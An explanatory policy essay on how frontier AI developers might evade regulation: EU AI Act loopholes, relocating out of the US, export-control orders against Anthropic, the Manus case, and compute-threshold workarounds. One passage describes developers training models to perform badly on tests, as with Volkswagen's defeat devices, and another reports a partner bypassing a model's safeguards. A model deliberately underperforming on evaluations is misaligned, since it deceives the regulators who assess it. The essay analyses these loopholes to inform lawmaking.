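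The accounting test was the best of these, because a bank can easily delete a guarantee but would struggle to stop reporting a subsidiary it controls. An AI law could use the same test. If Corvid, the imaginary developer, trained its models through a foreign subsidiary, a rule covering every company in Corvid's consolidated accounts would still apply to that subsidiary.

In the swaps case, unlike offshore radio, the regulator had plenty of power to enforce its rule but had drawn it too narrowly. JPMorgan has its headquarters in Manhattan and could not have ignored a fine from the CFTC. Britain's rule against stations like Caroline was broad, but there was nobody on the ship whom it could easily arrest.

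### What a government could use against an AI developer

In these cases, governments could most reliably reach a firm abroad through its customers, but mainly when those customers were businesses with something to lose. British advertisers obeyed the 1967 law because they had shops and factories in Britain. Individual listeners broke no law by tuning in, and BitMEX's customers were happy to trade after giving only an email address. A frontier developer that sells to banks and hospitals is in a similar position to Radio London. A developer that gives its model away has no paying customers for a government to warn off, and copies of the model will stay in use whatever happens to the developer.

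Regulators can use a foreign firm's suppliers to enforce rules when the firm cannot replace them. Radio Caroline, the offshore pirate station, replaced a British port with a Dutch one, then a Spanish one. The equivalent suppliers for an AI service are cloud companies, payment firms and Apple's and Google's app stores. There are few of them, and most do business in every rich country.

Arrests had the greatest effect on individuals but came last. BitMEX had operated for almost six years before prosecutors charged its founders. The EU AI Act provides for fines on companies that supply general-purpose models but not for prison sentences, so the European Commission cannot make the kind of threat that brought Zhao to Seattle.

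### What the EU AI Act covers

Under the AI Act, a company that supplies a general-purpose model or a finished application (an "AI system") in the EU has duties wherever it is established. The Act also covers a system that stays abroad if people use its output in the EU, but this test doesn't apply to models. The drafters added it to prevent circumvention, for example by a European company that sends data to a contractor abroad, has the contractor run a high-risk system on it, and gets back the results.

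The output test does not apply to general-purpose models themselves. A developer in Besmark that sells access to its model to customers in Madrid has supplied the model in the EU and must comply. If the developer refuses European customers but an insurer in Besmark uses the model to assess Spanish drivers, the insurer may be covered because it runs a system whose output people use in Spain, though the developer probably is not.

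A foreign developer must normally appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps documents and answers the Commission's questions. This gives officials someone to contact, but it does not put the developer's money or managers within their reach.

### Three levels of escape

Yew and colleagues sort the ways round the Act by how much of the law a firm would still face if it succeeded.

At the first level, the firm tries to fall outside the Act completely. It might add a human adviser or conventional software so that its product no longer seems to be an AI system, or keep the system outside the EU while still earning money there. Besides the foreign decision-maker who reads an AI system's output, Yew and colleagues describe a video service that runs its models abroad. The models label each film by its speech, images and sound. An ordinary program, also abroad, merges the labels into a single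 tag and sends only the tag to Europe. The firm could then argue that Europeans use the output of an ordinary program.

At the second level, the Act applies in principle but the firm claims an exemption. One exemption covers systems and models made solely for scientific research. Yew and colleagues compare it with the research exemption in whaling rules, under which Japan killed about 330 whales a year. A company could label its commercial development "research" and later use the results in products. A firm could also use the exemptions for open-source software by publishing a model that is too expensive for almost anyone else to run, or that lacks the documents needed to use it.

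At the third level, the firm accepts that it is covered and tries to get into a category with lighter rules. A company that sells software to schools, a high-risk use, might present it as a general-purpose model that happens to be good at teaching. A developer might choose tests on which its model looks unimpressive, or train the model to do badly on them, much as Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that reduced emissions during inspections. A firm can also try to pass its duties to someone else in the supply chain. Under EU privacy law, Microsoft has told students to ask their schools for information about their data, arguing that the schools controlled it.

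Some of these are much less useful to a frontier developer than others. The open-source exemption does not cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, which include the largest ones. The research exemption doesn't help once a company sells the model. A company that advertises its model as the best in the world would find it awkward to make the model do badly on tests deliberately, though it might try this for one ability, such as help with dangerous biology.

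### Could a firm profit while its system stays outside?

The claim at the first level is the most serious, because a firm that succeeded with it would have no obligations under the Act. Yew and colleagues support it mainly with analogies from other laws. They also admit that courts have not yet interpreted the Act and that some of their strategies may prove implausible.

Using a foreign decision-maker looks practical for a small number of valuable decisions. Suppose Corvid runs a recruitment service in Besmark, a country outside the EU, and ranks 200 applicants for an employer in Lyon. A recruiter in Besmark spends an hour on the ranking and sends the employer five names, which costs Corvid only €30. Corvid would argue that the employer used the recruiter's judgement. A court might well disagree if the five names were always the top five in the ranking, because the Act's preamble states that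 the output test exists to prevent circumvention. Corvid's argument would be stronger if the recruiter often departed from the ranking, but the human check would then also have some benefit.

Having a person handle each answer would not work for a chatbot, because it would cost too much and the answers would arrive too slowly for anyone to want them. If Corvid gave Europeans a million answers a day and a person spent one minute on each, the work would take about 16,700 hours a day, or more than 2,000 people on eight-hour shifts. At €20 an hour, that would cost around €120 million a year, some 300 times the highest compliance cost that Yew and colleagues cite for a single system or model.

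A frontier developer could do better by selling the results of a model and keeping the model itself. It could use an unreleased model in Besmark to discover a drug or trade European shares, and earn a good deal from Europe without supplying the model to anyone there. Medicines law and financial law would apply to the drug and the trades, but the officials enforcing those laws would have little reason to examine whether the model was safe. As models become more capable, this may become more attractive than selling subscriptions.

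### What companies have done so far

Firms' best-documented response to European rules has been to withhold products from the EU. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and in the EU that July. Apple's AI features reached European iPhones about five months after American ones. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024 and brought it to the EU at the end of February 2025. Little of this can be attributed to the AI Act. Bard's delay concerned privacy law, Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for large platforms, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025.

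These companies gave up European income while they waited, so they were not doing what Yew and colleagues describe. They came closer to the last of the four outcomes in Lancieri and colleagues' game, in which a firm withdraws from the market. But most of them returned within half a year, evidently because Europe had enough paying customers to make returning worthwhile.

Meta's case fits the taxonomy better. In July 2024 the company announced that it would not release its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, and complained of unpredictable regulation. The licence for Llama 3.2 that September gave no rights in those models to people living in the EU or companies based there, except as end users of products that contained them. An American company could therefore build one of the models into an app and offer it to Europeans, even though Meta had formally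 kept the model out of Europe. Llama 4 came with the same terms in April 2025.

Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU and another company still puts the model into a product for the European market, that company counts as the model's provider. The duties then fall on a company that European officials can reach through its customers. It may be a poor substitute for the developer, since a company that downloaded a finished model cannot describe how Meta trained it. A large app maker could refuse to use the model without that information, which would put some pressure on Meta, but a small one might use it anyway and hope that nobody asks for the information.

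When Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025 what it did with Italians' personal data, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores on 29 January, and the next day the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Italian officials would have struggled to enforce a fine in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, but they could more easily have acted against the app stores. DeepSeek's models were also free to download, and the order did not affect copies that people already had.

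Clearview AI is the closest real example of a firm profiting from Europeans while its system stays outside the EU. The American company collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet, including those of Europeans, and sold a search service mainly to American police forces. The AI Act prohibits systems that build face databases this indiscriminately, but only if someone supplies or uses them in the EU or uses their output there. A search by a detective in Florida would probably meet none of those conditions.

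EU privacy law has a wider test, which covers foreign companies that monitor people in Europe even if they sell nothing there. Authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have used it to fine Clearview more than €90 million in total. The company, which has no European office or customers to lose, appears to have largely ignored the fines. When the Dutch authority announced its fine in September 2024, it said it was investigating whether Clearview's directors could be held personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. If the complaint succeeds, the managers could face arrest when they visit Europe.

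## Could a frontier AI developer leave the country that regulates it?

A frontier developer would have to move its business out of the United States before it could ignore American law the way Clearview has ignored European fines. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argues that the president could stop such a move and probably would.

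### What a company would have to take with it

Redwood considers a company that wants to escape the American government's control altogether, perhaps because of a strict safety law or fear of political punishment. Moving its head office to Paris would not be enough if the company still rented computing power from Amazon, because American officials could give orders to Amazon. The company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including its model weights.

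A frontier AI developer could hardly move abroad in secret. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about the plan. Smugglers often move AI chips in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier developer would need to move millions. At 3,000 chips a shipment, even one million would take more than 330 shipments. Any cloud provider, bank or shipping firm that helped would risk prosecution too.

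The company could instead abandon its American assets and start again abroad. Redwood thinks the company would then lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States, and chip manufacturers depend on American equipment and software, so the US government could press both groups not to supply replacement computing power. Major international banks would not risk their American business to handle the company's payroll. Redwood found no good figures on where each developer's computing power is.

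### The powers a president could use

The Export Administration Regulations let the US Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. A company that ships its own chips to its own foreign data centre is exporting them, even though it sells nothing. The current chip rules mainly restrict exports to China and some other countries, so the government would probably need a new restriction to block a move to France, which the president can add without Congress.

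Commerce can act even faster by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Commerce had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Rozenshtein thinks export control law fits model weights well because the weights are the technology itself. No general rule covers them now, because the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's, but the government could still impose controls on a single developer by letter. The regulations exempt software that is already widely available. A developer could presumably use that exemption by publishing its weights, but that would give them to its rivals.

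To restrict the movement of money, Redwood relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). After declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the president can freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Moving a company abroad would almost certainly involve such transactions. A court that had just ruled against President Trump's use of the Act for tariffs might be sceptical of this use too, but Redwood argues that a ban on transactions, unlike a tariff, is not a tax.

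Using IEEPA to stop a developer from leaving raises two legal difficulties. First, the Act requires a threat from abroad, and a Californian company's wish to leave does not obviously count as one, although Redwood expects the phrase to be read broadly. Second, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Berman Amendment prevents the government from using IEEPA to control "informational materials". A developer could argue that its weights are such materials. Redwood lists model weights among the things the Act could block but does not discuss the amendment. Export controls look like the safer legal basis for stopping the transfer of weights abroad, and IEEPA for stopping the transfer of money.

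Staff are the hardest part of a company to keep in the country. Redwood accepts that individuals could probably leave with their own money, though what they remember would not replace the company's weights and code. The US government can restrict the work Americans do abroad. In October 2022 it required them to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China, and some companies took American staff off that work. A similar rule would be harder to justify for engineers who moved to Toronto.

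Redwood gives no example of a president stopping an American company from moving abroad. The closest precedent may be the wave of companies that moved their legal homes abroad to pay less tax. Medtronic, which makes medical devices, moved its legal home to Ireland in 2015 but kept its operational headquarters in Minneapolis. In April 2016 the Treasury tightened the tax rules to reduce the benefit of such moves, without forbidding them, and two days later the drug company Pfizer abandoned a $160 billion merger that would have made it Irish.

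### Chip sales, gradual moves and data centres abroad

The United States has been willing to sell advanced chips to China, but it may be less willing to let a developer leave. Redwood argues that chip exports earn money for American companies, while a departing developer would take its profits with it. Officials can also defend chip sales as a way to make other countries rely on American technology. And a government can stop chip sales later, but it would struggle to bring back a company that had left.

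The last point is the most convincing, but the chip sales show that commercial interests can outweigh security concerns. Nvidia would presumably be willing to supply a developer in Canada, and it would have reason to lobby against a ban.

Redwood also expects a backlash if a company moved its staff and data centres abroad gradually. As evidence of political will, it cites a Biden-era rule that required companies to keep at least half their computing power in the United States. But the Trump administration rescinded that rule and supported OpenAI's plan, announced in May 2025, for a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi. A developer can therefore build abroad with the government's approval, and each new site would leave it with less to lose in a later dispute.

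This is the weakest part of Redwood's case, although foreign data centres usually still need American chips. A company with 5 per cent of its computing power abroad could not survive being cut off at home. A company with 50 per cent abroad might survive if it could keep its foreign data centres running and find new customers, but the government would have had years to notice the build-up abroad.

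Redwood doubts that Washington would find a move to an ally more acceptable than a move to a rival. The United States has pressed foreign banks to disclose Americans' accounts, threatened allies over chip exports to China, and used sanctions to make European companies comply with its policy on Iran. It could limit the damage to relations with the ally by targeting the departing company's managers and its access to American cloud services.

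### Could another democracy attract a frontier lab?

Early in 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models. Some Europeans and Canadians suggested inviting the company to move. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Leicht sympathises with them but argues that no country could attract a whole frontier developer soon.

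Leicht describes frontier developers as "fairly thin wrappers around available compute". Anthropic had around a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming into use at a single American project. All the public AI computing in the EU's EuroHPC programme amounted to roughly 57,000 chips, less than 6 per cent as many. The most ambitious European project, a one-gigawatt supercomputer in France, had only reached a preliminary agreement, and the EU's planned "AI gigafactories" would not operate before 2028.

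Anthropic also needed American investors. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to do so before OpenAI did. Moving abroad would have meant restarting that process on a smaller stock exchange.

Leicht and Redwood therefore agree about a sudden departure, but Leicht is more hopeful about a gradual one. Leicht wants a group of allied democracies to host a sizeable minority of American developers' computing power and business. These countries could offer long government contracts, investment from pension funds, faster permits for power stations and data centres, and lower corporate taxes. In return, they would gain tax revenue and some assurance that nobody could easily cut off their access to frontier models. Leicht thinks they should reassure Washington throughout, because public offers to "rescue" Anthropic would invite retaliation and force the company to reject them.

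Under this plan, a host country could enforce its rules more easily because the developer would have a data centre on its territory. But Leicht also proposes that host countries relax copyright and data protection law so that developers can train there at least as freely as in America. A country could therefore weaken some of its rules to attract a developer that had no intention of leaving the United States.

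### OpenAI's threats to leave

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the EU AI Act, then still a draft, but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. He worried that the law would class models such as GPT-4 as high-risk. Within days he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. It opened an office in Dublin, and in July 2025 it said it would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

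Altman was threatening to withdraw a product from a market, which is much easier than moving a company. OpenAI's decision to stay is only moderate evidence that strict rules don't drive developers out, because the final Act was more favourable to general-purpose models than some drafts.

In 2025 OpenAI was trying to turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company, and California's attorney general was examining whether this would misuse charitable assets. That September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed moving the company out of the state as a last resort if California blocked the plan. OpenAI denied that it had any plans to leave. The next month the attorney general agreed not to oppose a revised plan and said the company had committed to staying in California.

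That dispute was about charity law, so it isn't evidence of how a developer would respond to a licence. But it does point to a limit of Redwood's argument, because a move from San Francisco to Austin is not an export and a president would have little reason to prevent it. If California's AI rules still applied after such a move, it would be because the developer still had customers or staff in the state.

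Redwood concludes that companies will be unable to use relocation as a bargaining chip. This may be too strong, because a threat to leave can work just by worrying officials. OpenAI's threats to leave Europe and California may have influenced negotiations even though the company never carried them out.

### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus, a start-up founded in China, left the country. It makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research and coding with little supervision. According to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, engineers at a Beijing company developed the early version, and the founders set up a Singapore company around 2023. In spring 2025 Manus raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American investment firm, and then moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore.

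China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports that moving its parent company's legal home let Manus get round American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms. By December 2025 Manus had 105 employees and annualised revenue above $100 million. On 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta. Press reports put the price at $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

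On 27 April 2026, China's main economic planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the companies to reverse it. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) describes this as the first time China had ordered the reversal of a completed deal under its rules for reviewing foreign investment on security grounds.

The buyer was American and the company it bought was Singaporean, so China needed a reason to treat the deal as its own business. The order referred to the Manus "project", not to any particular company. Chambers reconstructs the reasoning as follows:

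1. Manus began as research in China, by staff of a Chinese company.
2. The product, technology and team remained largely the same after the move.
3. Chinese law covers "indirect" foreign investment in China, including purchases that give a foreigner control of important technology.
4. China could therefore review the sale as an indirect foreign purchase of a Chinese project.

This is an inference, because the order included no reasons. Nobody can appeal against the order either. The reasoning has no obvious limit, because a company that moves still cannot change where its first engineers worked.

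Meta complied, possibly because it earned about $18 billion in 2024 from advertisers based in China, many times the price of Manus. From the beginning of June, Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Later that month, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that early investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion, and that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China.

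On 11 August Manus announced that it would operate independently again and delete some users' data from the period after the sale (AsiaOne, *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds*, 2026). By early September its founders were back in control, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026). It was still unclear who would own the company, and Tencent was a candidate to become its largest shareholder.

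Manus was much easier to move than a frontier developer would be, because it relied heavily on other companies' models and had no huge training centre to leave behind. China did not stop it from leaving in 2025, which counts a little against Redwood's assumption that a government will act at the moment of departure. But as with Pfizer, the government could wait and try to take away the benefit of moving. China later prevented the founders from selling the business to an American buyer, which removed much of the value of having left.

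### Anthropic and the order of June 2026

An American government order of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. The order, an "is informed" letter, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and covered even the foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported that the company faced possible prosecution.

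David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had revealed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

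Commerce began to relax the order after two weeks. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a second letter, dated 26 June, that let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The models had been offline for 18 days.

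The episode showed that officials could impose an export control on a leading developer in one afternoon, and that the developer would obey before any court had examined the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to. Because Anthropic was not trying to leave, the episode did not directly test Redwood's prediction.

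But the legal basis was shaky. For years the Commerce Department had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export if they did not hand over the underlying technology. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover it. An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

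These doubts matter less for relocation. A user abroad can query Fable without receiving the model's weights, but a developer moving abroad would have to send them there. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving a foreigner access to the weights probably does count as releasing technology. The part of the order that would stop a developer from leaving therefore has a stronger legal basis than the part that cut off ordinary customers.

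A developer might still escape the rules because of doubts about remote access. It could register in Canada, keep its chips in Texas and use them over the internet. Leicht expects the government to cut off such a company, but Congress may have to pass the bill before officials have clear legal authority to do so.

### Four things that can move

Leaving a country can mean moving a company's legal home, its staff, the place where it trains its models or the place where it offers them to customers. Each move affects different rules.

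| What moves | AI rules that would probably stop applying | AI rules that would probably still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Legal home | Very few | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU AI Act and American export controls |
| Staff | Local whistleblower protections; inspections at the company's offices | Rules on training and sale |
| Training site | Licences for training in the country; local copyright limits on training; identity checks at local data centres | Rules on release and sale |
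| Point of sale | Most EU AI Act duties on models; approval before release in that market | Rules where the developer trains its models or employs its staff |

Incorporating abroad changes little for a developer, as with reincorporating in another American state, and it could make matters worse. American export rules treat a company incorporated abroad as a foreign person, so if Anthropic had been registered in Ireland, it might have needed a licence under the June order to receive its own models.

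Moving staff abroad would mainly weaken supervision. The government evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act would have a much harder job if the researchers worked in Singapore, and SB 53 might not protect a whistleblowing engineer in London from dismissal.

Moving training abroad frees a developer from a country's rules on training but not from its rules on release, as the Google Books case suggested. The EU has tried to prevent developers from avoiding its copyright rules this way. The preamble to its AI Act says that a company offering a general-purpose model in the EU must have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, wherever it trained the model.

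A developer escapes the most duties by no longer selling in the country that regulates it, but it also loses its revenue there. Suppose that Corvid earns $2 billion a year, $1.2 billion of it in Arland, and that waiting for an Arland licence would again cost it $300 million. If Arland requires the licence for release, Corvid can avoid it only by giving up $1.2 billion a year, four times the cost of waiting. If Arland requires the licence only for training, Corvid can train in Besmark and keep its Arland customers. Even if computing power cost $150 million more in Besmark, the move would save Corvid $150 million.

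A legislature worried about developers moving abroad should therefore regulate the release of models as well as their training. Any developer that could find enough chips abroad could easily avoid a rule that covered only training. The training rule is still needed because a release rule would not cover a developer that used a dangerous model only inside its own company.

### Would a government that can hold a developer regulate it?

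The United States is the country best able to stop frontier developers from leaving, but it has no federal licensing law, and its government came to office promising fewer rules. A president who valued these companies and disliked licensing could block a company's departure and then remove the rule that made it want to leave.

That is a fair objection to using Redwood's argument as a reason to expect strict regulation, but it is weaker once Congress has passed the regulation. A president would want to keep a frontier developer in the country for military and economic reasons, whether or not he liked the licensing law, and keeping it there would also keep it within reach of that law.

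The larger problem is how much discretion these powers give the president. He could let a friendly company move its chips abroad and forbid a critic to do the same. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* read the June order as part of a feud with Anthropic and called the result an arbitrary licensing system imposed after the fact. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

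Still, the order shows that this administration is willing to interfere with a frontier model. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a White House that opposes regulation in principle but intervenes company by company, without clear rules. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. The administration had the power to act but had published no test for deciding which models were too dangerous.

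Human Progress values companies' freedom to leave as a check on bad government, so it has the most reason to worry if Redwood is right. Redwood lists democratic decline and the use of government power as a weapon among the reasons a developer might want to leave. Export controls that could keep a developer under a sensible safety law could also keep it under a government that was punishing it for its politics.

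## Can a developer stay under a compute threshold?

A developer can escape the main duties of a frontier AI law without leaving the country if its models stay below the compute threshold. Legislators based the threshold on training computation because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. But *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways to get a better model without a matching rise in the computation that the law counts: fine-tuning a model, using an old model to help train a new one, enlarging an old model, and using more computation each time someone uses the model. A developer may also end up below a threshold without trying to, as with OpenAI's o1-mini.

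### What the laws count

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total. Its provider must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

Developers calculate their own training compute, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let them do so by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed the chips reach. For Nvidia's H100 chip, the guidelines use a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second and an assumed share of 50%. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about 23 days.

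A developer must estimate a model's training compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the compute threshold. The estimate may be off by up to 30 per cent, so a developer that honestly reports 9×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could actually have used 1.17×10<sup>25</sup>, which is above the threshold.

In general, the developer must count all computation that adds to the model's abilities. The guidelines settle some harder cases, several of which involve synthetic data (training data that an AI model has produced).

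| Counts towards the EU total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, the first and usually largest stage | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Fine-tuning and other later training by the same developer | Experiments that only teach the staff something |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including data the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is public |
| The earlier training of any existing weights built into the model | The earlier training of a "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from |

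In its guidelines, the European Commission excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic data from a developer's total, because developers may be unable to tell such data from other public data. A developer could therefore lower its total by publishing the data it generated, though its rivals could then use that data too. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

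The American state laws set the threshold ten times higher. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would take the same 10,000 chips nearly eight months. The total includes compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. The final wording of New York's RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is almost the same.

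The first version of New York's frontier AI law covered models that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million in computation, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, which means trained on the larger model's outputs. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 removed both the cost test and the distillation clause.

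The United States also had a federal threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025 (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). Pistillo and Villalobos wrote their American proposals for that order, but they fit the state laws equally well because the threshold is the same.

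### Fine-tuning that amounts to retraining

Fine-tuning is further training on selected data, usually to make a model better at a particular task or better behaved. It typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation. Pistillo and Villalobos worry that a developer could train a model to just below the threshold and then fine-tune it so heavily that it has in effect trained a larger one. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have allowed this, because it counted fine-tuning only if the original model was above 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

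A law could count all fine-tuning toward the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos think this goes too far, because regulators could not keep track of so many small changes. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama alone.

They look instead for the smallest amount of extra training that makes a measurable difference. Their measure is test loss, which reflects how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In the data they use, test loss varies by about 1 per cent by chance, so they want a fall of about 2 per cent before they call an improvement real. A published formula known as the Chinchilla scaling law relates loss to computation, and from it they calculate how much the computation must grow:

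0.98<sup>−1/0.15</sup> ≈ 1.144

The calculated increase is 14.4 per cent. The proposal is to round this up to 15 per cent and count fine-tuning only when it exceeds that share of the original training computation, whether in one step or several.

However, test loss is an average, so a model can gain one dangerous skill while its test loss hardly changes. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge in a footnote that one method drastically improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original computation.

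California and New York chose the simpler rule of counting all of a developer's fine-tuning. Suppose Corvid trains a model with 9×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and fine-tunes it with another 1.2×10<sup>25</sup>, or 13 per cent as much. The state laws would count both, for a total of 1.02×10<sup>26</sup>, and cover the model, while the 15 per cent rule would leave it out. For a developer's own models, the states' rule looks better, since a company that can afford such a training run knows how much computing it has used.

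### Training a new model from an old one

Distillation is the best-known way to reuse a model. It trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually larger. Two related methods, kickstarting and reincarnation, use trained AI agents to speed up the training of new ones.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut the computation needed by a factor of up to about ten. In one experiment, a kickstarted agent matched an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Reincarnated agents needed 10 to 15 times less computation to match the earlier agent, but only 2 to 5 times less to surpass it. The smaller saving is more relevant to a developer that wants to advance the frontier.

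The evidence on distillation is mixed. Several examples compare the sizes of two models rather than the computation used to train them. In the one set of results that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models saved 60 per cent of the computation, a 2.5-fold reduction. They warn that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure such savings.

They offer two corrections. A law could cover every student model whose teacher is above the threshold. It could also lower the threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in the EU and 10<sup>25</sup> in the United States.

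Suppose Corvid trains a new model with 2×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, including the work of generating its training data from an older model. The older model took 9×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so it is below the EU line too, and the first correction would not apply. The result then depends on how officials treat the reuse:

| Method of counting | Treated as | Above the EU line of 10<sup>25</sup>? |
|---|---|---|
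| Commission's guidelines, if the new model learns from the old one's outputs | 2×10<sup>24</sup> | No |
| Allowing for a tenfold saving, as Pistillo and Villalobos propose | 2×10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |
| Allowing for a saving of 2.5 times | 5×10<sup>24</sup> | No |
| Commission's guidelines, if the new model is built on the old one's weights | 1.1×10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |

Corvid's model should count as above the threshold only if reusing the old model cut the compute needed by more than a factor of five. A flat tenfold correction would therefore bring some models under the Act that are no more capable than others it excludes. But under the Commission's rule, Corvid can get below the threshold by training on the old model's answers (distillation) instead of reusing its weights. This gives developers near the threshold a reason to choose distillation even where it is not the best engineering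 choice.

A developer could also train a teacher model well above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a small student model distilled from it. Under the state laws, training a frontier model makes a company a frontier developer, even if it never releases the model, and a large frontier developer must report on risks from internal use. But the student is not a frontier model, so the company can release it without the report the laws require for a new frontier model. The first version of New York's law would have covered the student.

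### Enlarging a trained model

A developer can add new, untrained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to a finished model and continue training. Because part of the larger model is already trained, it improves faster than a model of the same size trained from scratch. The studies that Pistillo and Villalobos collected found that this method used between 20 and 76 per cent less compute.

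A legislator must first decide whether the enlarged model counts as a new one. If it did, Corvid could train a model with 6×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, enlarge it, and train it with another 6×10<sup>25</sup>, staying below a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold each time. California and New York prevent this by including the compute used for material modifications, and the EU by including the compute used to train the existing weights. Under all three sets of rules, the total would be 1.2×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

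None of them adjusts for the saving itself. Pistillo and Villalobos would halve the threshold for enlarged models, to 5×10<sup>24</sup> in the EU, or cut it to 2×10<sup>24</sup> to allow for the largest savings. This is the least convincing of their proposals. By the estimates Barnett cites, training methods improve so fast that a one-off saving of 50 per cent looks small. A separate threshold for each efficient technique would soon be unmanageable. Reviewing the general threshold often would be simpler, and the Commission can already change the EU threshold without a new Act.

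### More computation at the time of use

A model can also do better by using more computation on each request, for example by reasoning at length or by making many attempts and picking the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training computation. Most abilities stop improving beyond that point, but in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times the usual computation per request can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training computation.

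Their correction counts the extra computation a model uses to answer a request as the training it replaces. By their estimate, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would normally use about 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP on a request. If its developer let it use 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP, the law would treat it as a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

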